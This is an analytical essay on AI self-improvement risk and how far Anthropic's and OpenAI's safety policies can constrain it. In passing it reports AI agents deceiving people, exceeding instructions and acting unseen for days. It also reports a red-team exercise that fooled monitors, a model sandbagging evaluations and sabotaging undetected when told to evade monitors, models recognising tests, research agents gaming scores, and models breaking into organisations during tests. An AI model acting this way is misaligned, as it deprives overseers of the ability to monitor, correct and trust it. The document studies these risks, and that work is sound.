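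The July incident roughly fits this judgement. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so the incident wasn't quite a rogue deployment, but the agents acted for days without the company's knowledge, and it began stopping them once it investigated. METR had also found that agents on hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the job or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

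Each company in this exercise could redact private information about itself, or withdraw without the public finding out. METR says it stands by its conclusions, and it planned a similar exercise for late 2026. But if the same terms applied, the company with the worst results would have the most reason to leave, and outsiders might not know that anyone had left.

### When a model's reasoning gets harder to read

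Today's models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. METR found that the best models of early 2026 did their hardest thinking in words. This is fairly reassuring, because if a model can't plan something complicated without writing the plan down, a monitor can read the plan.

A METR researcher tested this by working inside Anthropic for several weeks and playing the part of a misbehaving AI. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Readable reasoning is therefore an important safeguard, and it depends on how developers build and train their models.

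The Stack quotes OpenAI's documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes there than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

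OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But better behaviour is harder to establish if a model is also better at hiding misbehaviour, because fewer flags could mean that the monitors missed more.

Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, which makes the first explanation more likely. But these tests are less convincing if a model can tell when it is being tested. Pistillo and colleagues say that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. They also report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, such as "Hacker-Opus". Because the researchers knew which models were misaligned, they could confirm that the tests had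 failed, but this result doesn't show how often ordinary models hide misalignment.

Models' reasoning could become harder to read as developers change how models work. Astra's "looped" design passes information through the same parts of the network several times, which allows more computation before the model writes anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about the effect on Astra than about other companies copying and extending the design until they could no longer read their models' reasoning. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might". METR's reassuring finding depended on models being unable to reason at length without writing their reasoning down, so it may not apply to models with a different design.

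### Can AI speed up safety research too?

The main counterargument is that AI can also do safety research. If better models find more flaws and more ways to fix them, each generation could be safer than the last.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this with agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to make small, openly available models less prone to ten known failures, such as deception, telling users what they want to hear and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train the small model for about half an hour on one chip, got a score and tried again.

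The score made it hard to succeed by improving on just one test. For each of three to five tests, Chen and colleagues measured what fraction of the gap to a perfect result a method closed, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and kept one test hidden from the agents.

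On the hidden test, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop a method. On all seven failures that the researchers worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after a little over six hours on average.

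The comparison is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and refine their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so a company could try far more ideas than before.

The experiment closest to recursive self-improvement used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65% using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing the same score the researchers used to judge the result.

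The small number of examples also supports the second premise. If one model can noticeably improve another with 2,400 examples, a flawed model could presumably make its successor worse with a similarly small number.

The agents sometimes cheated, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the methods they reported came from those attempts. They note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so the same checks might work less well on agents that tried harder.

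These results show that AI can do useful safety research when people already know the failure and have a good test for it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the most important safety questions don't have such tests. A developer can measure capability gains by training a model and running a benchmark. But the only direct way to learn whether a powerful model would cause a disaster if given the chance is to give it the chance, which would be reckless. So researchers have to use indirect evidence and judge what it means.

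AI may be especially bad at this kind of judgement if developers train it on human approval, because it will learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice and keep the ones they miss. Even an honest AI system could therefore produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains errors too, but in most fields researchers can correct a mistake when a later experiment fails. In safety research, they might discover one only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

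Some safety experiments also take much longer than the half hour Chen and colleagues needed to test a method, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They expect safety to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capabilities.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how large the difference could be. Suppose AI makes easily checked research ten times faster and doesn't speed up the rest. If 80% of capabilities research and 50% of safety research is easy to check (both shares are invented for illustration), capabilities research becomes about 3.6 times faster and safety research about 1.8 times faster. Safety researchers would then get about half as much done for each step in capabilities as they did before.

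A company could make up for this by moving people and computing power to safety work, or by waiting for the slower results before it uses a new model for research. Either would slow its capabilities research, and the faster that research is going, the more progress the company gives up each week it waits.

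## What company commitments say and what they can guarantee

A company may most need to stop its research when it has the most to lose by stopping. A frontier safety policy is an attempt to make that decision in advance. How well this works depends on the policy's wording and on who can change it.

### The parts of a commitment

"We will pause if our models become too dangerous" sounds like a commitment, but nobody could tell whether a company had kept it. To check a commitment, outsiders need to know six things:

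1. The threshold, or what has to happen before the company must act.
2. The test the company uses to find out whether it has happened.
3. Who judges the result.
4. What the company must then do.
5. The exceptions that let it do less.
6. Who may amend any of this, and how quickly.

A weakness in one part of a commitment can make the other parts ineffective. Suppose a company makes a fairly precise promise to halt training once AI has doubled the pace of its research. If the chief executive decides whether the pace has doubled, and the board can raise the threshold to tripling the week before it is reached, outsiders learn little more from the promise than what the company currently plans to do.

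Companies also publish statements that resemble commitments. A company that makes a forecast breaks no promise if the forecast is wrong. An intention is a plan that the company may drop. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety projects with target dates, as a set of public goals and not as hard commitments. A legal duty is different again, because a court or regulator can enforce it after the company has changed its mind. (Some laws now give published safety policies this kind of force.)

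One document can mix commitments, expectations and disclaimers, so the wording of each statement matters. Anthropic commits that it "will" keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development if its models reach its self-improvement threshold. But it only "broadly expects" to lead the industry in reducing risk, and it writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about how safe AI this advanced would be.

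### Two thresholds for self-improvement

Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* each set a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, and version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI could replace all the company's researchers at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation and looks set to accelerate further | "Critical": a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
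| Earlier warning level | None for AI research, though Anthropic says adding one may be sensible | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| Test | A comparison of rates of progress, with no fixed benchmark | Automated evaluations, deeper studies if needed, then an overall judgement |
| Who judges | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal advisory group recommends and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee |
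| Response | Security research, logging, alignment assessments and a published risk report; delay only in certain situations | Halt further development until the company has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
| Exceptions for rivals | A delay can end when Anthropic no longer has a significant lead | Safeguards can be weaker if a rival has released a comparable system without them |
| Who may amend it | The board, after consulting a trust that helps choose directors | OpenAI |

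Anthropic defines a doubling as making two years' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research labour does not produce twice the progress.

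Automation only has to plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so Anthropic doesn't have to prove that AI caused it. This standard is sensible because even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal records, could only guess at AI's share.

The baseline is harder to deal with. Anthropic compares the new pace with the pace it would have expected without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it had previously sustained over at least three generations of models. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method, so an honest analyst could put Anthropic above or below the threshold. The result depends on who is judging, as it did when Anthropic had to decide this in November 2026.

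In the July version, Anthropic also clarified that AI does not cross the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose ideas have become so hard to find that people alone would progress at half their old pace, and AI restores the old pace. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, even though AI has doubled progress compared with what people could do alone. It reasons that the trend might continue as before if AI's help kept offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

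That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect an explosion. It works less well for protecting human control, which depends on how much of the research people can still check. A company whose AI did 90% of the research at a constant pace might meet neither half of Anthropic's definition, because AI hadn't replaced all the researchers and progress hadn't doubled.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is much further away. A company moving five times as fast as in 2024 would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate in three months, and two and a half years of it in six. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on a discussion forum, estimates that about three years of progress could build up before the rule took effect. That fits if the "several months" in OpenAI's definition means about seven, but OpenAI doesn't give a number. A company that settled at four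 times the 2024 pace would never meet this part of the definition.

OpenAI could still act sooner on the other part, the superhuman research-scientist agent, which it describes as a leading indicator. But the framework doesn't specify what such an agent would have to do. The same critique points out that self-improvement was the only category in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation that no outside group had evaluated.

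It proposes a simpler rule, under which OpenAI would halt when an independent body finds that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. This would settle who judges. But two months is about 330 working hours, and METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Someone would have to build a much longer test before models reached the two-month threshold.

OpenAI's response is stronger on paper because it promises to halt. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. Read literally, the halt would last only until OpenAI had written those safeguards down. The framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so a fair reader would expect them to be in place and working. People inside the company could still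 disagree in good faith about when training may resume.

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's combines an early threshold with a firm promise to stop. Anthropic would have to act earlier than OpenAI, but mostly by investigating and reporting. OpenAI would have to stop, but perhaps only after years' worth of extra progress.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level. The 2025 version was still in force on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in GPT-6 Astra.

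Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its current framework, which it would "evolve". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described the rewrite as already under way.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a new Preparedness Framework by mid-November. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It added that it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists posts from 7 October to 9 November, and none is a new Preparedness Framework.

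OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers safeguards in research, internal deployment and public release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of that post, OpenAI now uses a "safety case" process that requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A safety case, long used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

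OpenAI has therefore changed its practice faster than its policy. That is better than the reverse, since safeguards protect people whether or not a policy mentions them. But outsiders can hold the company to a practice only if it has publicly promised to continue it. Its most recent public thresholds for self-improvement date from April 2025.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

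Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and listed the controls the company would need as its models became more capable.

The next version, in October 2024, kept this promise and added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. It also gave Anthropic more room for judgement, because the company now had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had rushed its teams. In March 2025 it split the AI research threshold into two levels: the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the ability to dramatically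 accelerate progress.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Even so, Anthropic chose to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it released the previous model.

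Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some unilateral commitments in the old policy are now only recommendations, such as providing a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic still commits to some safeguards regardless of what its competitors do, including its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

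Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, since the danger to the public depends on every developer. Anthropic thinks that a pause by one company could make things worse, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the old policy's higher security levels alone, because protecting a model against the most capable governments would probably require help from national security agencies.

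A company that promises security it cannot achieve gives people false confidence, and a narrower promise that it can keep may be worth more. Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish its reasoning about the total risk from its models, including whether their benefits justify it. If the company goes ahead partly because other developers pose similar risks, it must say so and compare its safeguards with theirs.

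But Anthropic already faced the collective action problem in 2023, when it had competitors and made the promise regardless of what they did. It even writes in the new policy that a situation in which one developer pauses while others race ahead "has not yet arisen". The clear change by 2026 was that its models were much closer to the threshold, so the promise was much more likely to constrain it.

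The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, accuses Anthropic in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) of abandoning its promise to pause and "removing key tripwires for RSI". The first charge is accurate about the unconditional promise. The second is partly right, because Anthropic has removed the separate level for automating entry-level research but still has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. A new threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings partly overlaps with the removed level, but there Anthropic mainly commits to describing the risk in its reports.

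In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi criticizes the strategy behind the policy. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. thezvi agrees that this happens, but he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low for superintelligence, and he argues that a company could set the example from second place. If so, the need to stay at the frontier is a weaker excuse for dropping the promise than Anthropic suggests. Staying there would still matter for research that can only be done on the most capable models.

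Anthropic has amended the policy four more times since February, and two of those changes concerned the self-improvement threshold. In April it clarified that "double the rate of progress" refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The distinction is real, but this reading also makes the threshold harder to reach, since staff were soon reporting that their own productivity had risen fourfold or more. In July it added the rule about progress that AI only keeps from slowing. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

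### When a rival can change the promise

Anthropic's policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. They apply once Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the self-improvement threshold. If Anthropic is in the lead, they also apply when it will have such a model very soon.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
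| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue this strongly | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| At least one close competitor cannot argue this | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other two, and it may well describe the usual case. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If just one of them were careless, Anthropic would no longer have any duty to wait.

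Companies keep their best models and many of their safeguards secret, so Anthropic will seldom have "clear" or "strong" evidence about all of its rivals. Anthropic accepts that it will often not know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

Suppose two equally advanced companies adopt this policy and neither can yet show that its models are safe. Each would have to delay if the other had strong safeguards. Because neither does, both could continue development while fully complying with their policies.

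Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even when these promises don't apply, and in November it postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks. But outsiders can count only on the minimum set by the policy, even though the company can do more.

OpenAI's adjustment clause, by contrast, lets the company lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

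Suppose OpenAI would normally require safeguards that stop 99% of attempts at some kind of misuse, and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that stop 60%. The condition about staying ahead of the rival would allow OpenAI to drop to 61%. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition. It might argue that determined attackers would use the rival's model, so weakening OpenAI's safeguards would change little.

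This reasoning fits misuse better than self-improvement. An attacker can choose whichever of two public models has weaker safeguards, which limits what the other model's safeguards achieve. But if a misaligned internal model at OpenAI helps build the next one, the danger comes from OpenAI's own research, and a rival's recklessness adds a separate danger without reducing this one.

The clause was also a change for OpenAI, which had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Experts were divided about the new framework, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

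### Why promises get harder to keep

Economists call a plan "time inconsistent" if it looks best when someone makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out. A promise to pause AI research is a good example.

A hypothetical company expects that promising to pause at a dangerous threshold will earn it $1 billion worth of trust from customers, staff and governments. A pause would cost $5 billion, but the company sees only a 10% chance of ever reaching the threshold. The expected cost is $0.5 billion, so the promise is worth making.

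When the company reaches the threshold, it already has most of the benefit, and keeping the promise now costs the full $5 billion. If breaking the promise would lose it $2 billion in trust, it comes out $3 billion ahead. It may do better still by amending the promise beforehand, because it can then truthfully say that it followed its policy.

A company can break a commitment without anyone being dishonest. The managers who made it may have meant to keep it, and their successors may sincerely believe that circumstances have changed. It is therefore more useful to ask what a company's leaders would lose by breaking a commitment than whether they are sincere.

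Recursive self-improvement makes the problem worse because it both triggers the promise to pause and increases the progress a company loses by keeping it. At its old pace, Anthropic would have lost 3.4 points on its capabilities index by pausing for three months. At the pace that METR's main estimate implies, it would lose about 6.5. Unless its rivals have sped up as well, the pause would also give them time to catch up just when a lead has become more valuable.

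A company has some incentive to pause, because it would suffer too if its model caused a disaster, and the public will probably be more attentive when the danger is close. But the company would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe and nearly all the losses from its own pause.

*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind. In its August post, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. It is easier for a company to promise such a safeguard than to keep paying for it while a rival uses that computing power for research.

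A company also risks little by making a promise whose condition is unlikely to be met, so it could make one whether or not it was sincere. In June, Anthropic proposed a worldwide pause on frontier development that would apply only if no competitor exploited it. Daily Sabah reported that many people thought this condition nearly impossible to meet soon. The AI critic Gary Marcus told the paper that both companies' talk of a slowdown looked to him like marketing ahead of their stock market listings.

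### What a company can do about it

The most practical answer is for companies to start building safeguards before they reach the threshold that requires them. If a safeguard takes six months to build, a company that starts five months before the threshold has to pause for only one month instead of six, and it is much more likely to keep a promise to pause for that long.

Anthropic's roadmap works partly in this way. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal system to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic rewards for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in early October, after comparing the system with reward programmes it ran between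 April and September. By April it had also launched the ambitious security research projects it had promised.

Another answer is to give the decision to someone who doesn't bear the cost of a pause. Anthropic has partly done this. Normally its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, the assessment needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. This check is well placed because "others will do it anyway" is likely to be the most tempting argument when a pause is expensive.

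The trust has less power over the policy itself. The chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it could in principle announce a weaker promise and start relying on it the same day. Requiring a few months' notice for any change that loosened the policy would help a good deal. Changes that tightened the policy, and corrections that didn't affect the company's obligations, could still take effect immediately.

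### What outsiders can check

A company fully controls its own procedures, so it can promise these with some confidence. Anthropic commits to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also commits to give the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, show where it has redacted the public version, and let staff report possible breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside organisation is supposed to review whether Anthropic followed the main procedures.

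These promises help people notice when Anthropic breaks its commitments. If it went eight months without publishing a report, anyone could see that. If the public report were misleading, a few hundred employees could tell, and Anthropic says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

Outside review of the risk reports is more limited. Anthropic must arrange one when it concludes that a model has crossed the self-improvement threshold and the public report leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. Whether outsiders must check the company's reasoning therefore depends on its own judgement about the threshold. The trust can now demand a review in other cases, which reduces this problem without removing it.

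Anthropic's record under its first policy gives some idea of how such promises fare. In October 2024 it reviewed its own compliance over the previous year and listed four shortfalls:

| What Anthropic fell short on | What it did next |
|---|---|
| It finished an evaluation three days after the three-month limit | Clarified how it counts the interval and extended it to six months |
| It replaced the specified test of autonomy without updating the policy | Rewrote the ambiguous passage |
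| Some evaluations left out basic methods for getting the best performance from a model | Began tracking such gaps |
| One set of evaluations was not designed to show the required sixfold safety margin | Changed the policy to reflect that nobody could yet estimate such margins confidently |

Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than a minimal risk, which seems fair for a 2024 model. It also deserves credit for disclosing a three-day delay that nobody outside the company would have noticed. But in three of the four cases it responded by changing the policy's text, and two of those changes loosened the requirement. Each change had a reasonable explanation, but a series of such changes can still turn a strict policy into a loose one.

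A self-review is also weak evidence of compliance, because the company decides what to look for and how serious each failure is. The annual outside review should be more reliable, but Anthropic limits it to procedure and excludes "substantive outcomes". A company could therefore pass the review and still be wrong about whether its model was safe.

The promises Anthropic has kept were ones it could carry out alone with moderate resources. It published the sabotage report, launched the security projects and finished the testing system early. The promise it withdrew was open-ended and could have stopped its main business for an unknown length of time. OpenAI's longest-standing promises haven't faced the same test for self-improvement, because its Critical threshold is much further away.

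### When nobody knows how to make the model safe

A company cannot guarantee that its models will be safe, even if it would do anything to keep its commitments. It can promise to build a monitor, but it doesn't control whether the monitor catches a model that is trying to hide something, and it might not find out until too late.

A company can commit either to a result or to an effort. It might commit to a result by promising not to train a more capable model until it has shown that the current one is safe. If nobody knows how to show this, the company would have to pause until someone does, which could take many years. It might instead commit to an effort, such as applying the best safeguards available. It can always keep that promise, but those safeguards may not be good enough.

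Anthropic's old policy mostly promised results, while its new one mostly promises effort. OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level is a promise of a result, but it doesn't yet specify that result in detail. By moving towards promises of effort, companies are being more honest about what they can deliver, but this also means that a company could keep every unilateral promise it has made and still build a system that people can't control.

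Anthropic recommends that the whole industry be held to a standard that falls somewhere between the two, a "strong argument" for safety. This demands more than effort, but someone has to decide whether the argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment. It also warns that once AI does much of the research behind these arguments, reviewers will have to consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Partly for this reason, it thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge the arguments of all frontier developers, which no company can bring about by its own promise.

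## What companies did when their own warning signs appeared

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had reached the self-improvement threshold in its own policy. By then OpenAI had twice paused some of its training and dropped a model it had planned to release. In each case the company had to decide how much progress to give up, and its written commitments were only one of several things that could have influenced that decision.

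### A weak argument for the right conclusion

In its first risk report, from February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material and found that the evidence didn't adequately support it.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6. Among other weaknesses, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because, since the model's release, METR had run its own tests and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field. Anthropic then prepared some changes to the report, but METR still considered the support for the conclusion inadequate in its updated *Review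 of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

This did little harm while Anthropic's models were far below the threshold. But by the summer the company needed to know how close a later model was, and it could not have learned that from a small survey.

### How close Anthropic was in August

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August, covered February to July. It rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. Anthropic also estimated that the acceleration in its research was less than 2x.

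*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR read the unredacted report and calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the acceleration was 1.97x. Over a year, the difference between 1.97x and 2x is only about 11 days of progress at the old pace, which is too small for anyone to measure.

Anthropic's decision not to declare the threshold crossed was still defensible. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The public wording is harder to defend. "Less than a factor of 2" accurately describes 1.97, but few readers would have guessed from it that the company was within measurement error of its own threshold.

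METR published its calculation on 5 November, twelve weeks after the report. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not.

### Two statements in two days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. Its statements changed quickly.

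| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report | Acceleration is below 2x |
| 26 October | Prospectus | It may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It has failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
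| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The last two positions are compatible because only one of the two ways to meet the threshold depends on a single model, and Anthropic didn't think Mythos 5.2 was close to replacing all its researchers. The other way is a doubling in the pace of progress, whether Anthropic has already observed it or only expects it. The November determination relied on future models and the company's overall pace.

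It makes sense to count expectations as warning signs, because benchmark scores come after the research that produced them. A company that waited for proof could spend months handing more of its research over to AI.

But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. As Zinner points out, Anthropic's filing didn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration the company expects from them or when, so it is hard to tell what changed between "may imminently meet" on 2 November and "have met" eight days later. METR's assessment came out in between, and thezvi quotes Cotra as writing that the threshold already looked crossed. That may have put pressure on Anthropic, but it can't have surprised the company much, since METR had worked mostly from Anthropic's own records.

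Anthropic made the disclosure in the same amendment that set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes the amendment but doesn't mention the threshold. Two days after the disclosure, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic's clearest statement about RSI probably appeared in a prospectus because a company that misleads investors there runs a legal risk.

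### What the threshold required

At the threshold, Anthropic's policy mainly calls for logging, security research, alignment assessments and reports. The logging is part of what the company calls "eyes on everything", in which AI searches the records for insider threats from people or models.

In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy. On 10 November the company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

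All of this can happen while research continues at full speed. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on competitors, so it could probably have crossed its threshold and carried on as before without breaking its policy.

Relying on expected models also makes it unclear whether Anthropic's duty to arrange an outside review has started. That duty applies only if a model has crossed the threshold, and existing models may not have.

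Soon after Anthropic adopted the new policy in February, thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The events of November mostly support that description, but Anthropic did keep its promise to publish its reasoning. Without the August report, METR would have had no calculation to check.

### The steps of 30 November

Twenty days after the determination, Amodei announced several changes at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He described them as first steps towards voluntarily following a law he wants the United States to pass, and he hopes to formalise them over time.

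The most novel step is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Amodei calls the waiting period an "experiment", a word he doesn't use for the other steps. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it over time.

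Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by then. It also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models and that Amodei called the delays "costly".

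Dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run the models, had already moved to safety and security work, and Mathur reports that more than 100 others are following, including some senior technical leaders. They have built highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic now also assesses whether a major algorithmic advance would make a model less safe or harder to monitor before including it in training. This assessment could matter more than the delay, because a design change can make reasoning unreadable in every later generation of models.

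The threshold determination can't have directly caused the pretraining delay. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, two weeks before the determination, telling investors that it had recently postponed a new base model by more than a month to protect it better against theft. Amodei says that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision. In July, after staff reviewed 141,000 test runs, Anthropic had reported that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Even so, the company presents the delay as a choice to hold itself to a higher standard.

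How much that choice slows Anthropic depends on the measure. Amodei regards six weeks as substantial when rivals are often only a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures model to estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

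Both could be right. A customer waiting for the next base model gets it six weeks late, but researchers keep looking for better methods during those weeks and can build what they find into the training run. Anthropic has recently gained about 26 points a year on its capabilities index. At that pace, it would lose about three points if all progress stopped for six weeks, and about 0.2 points from a delay of two to three days.

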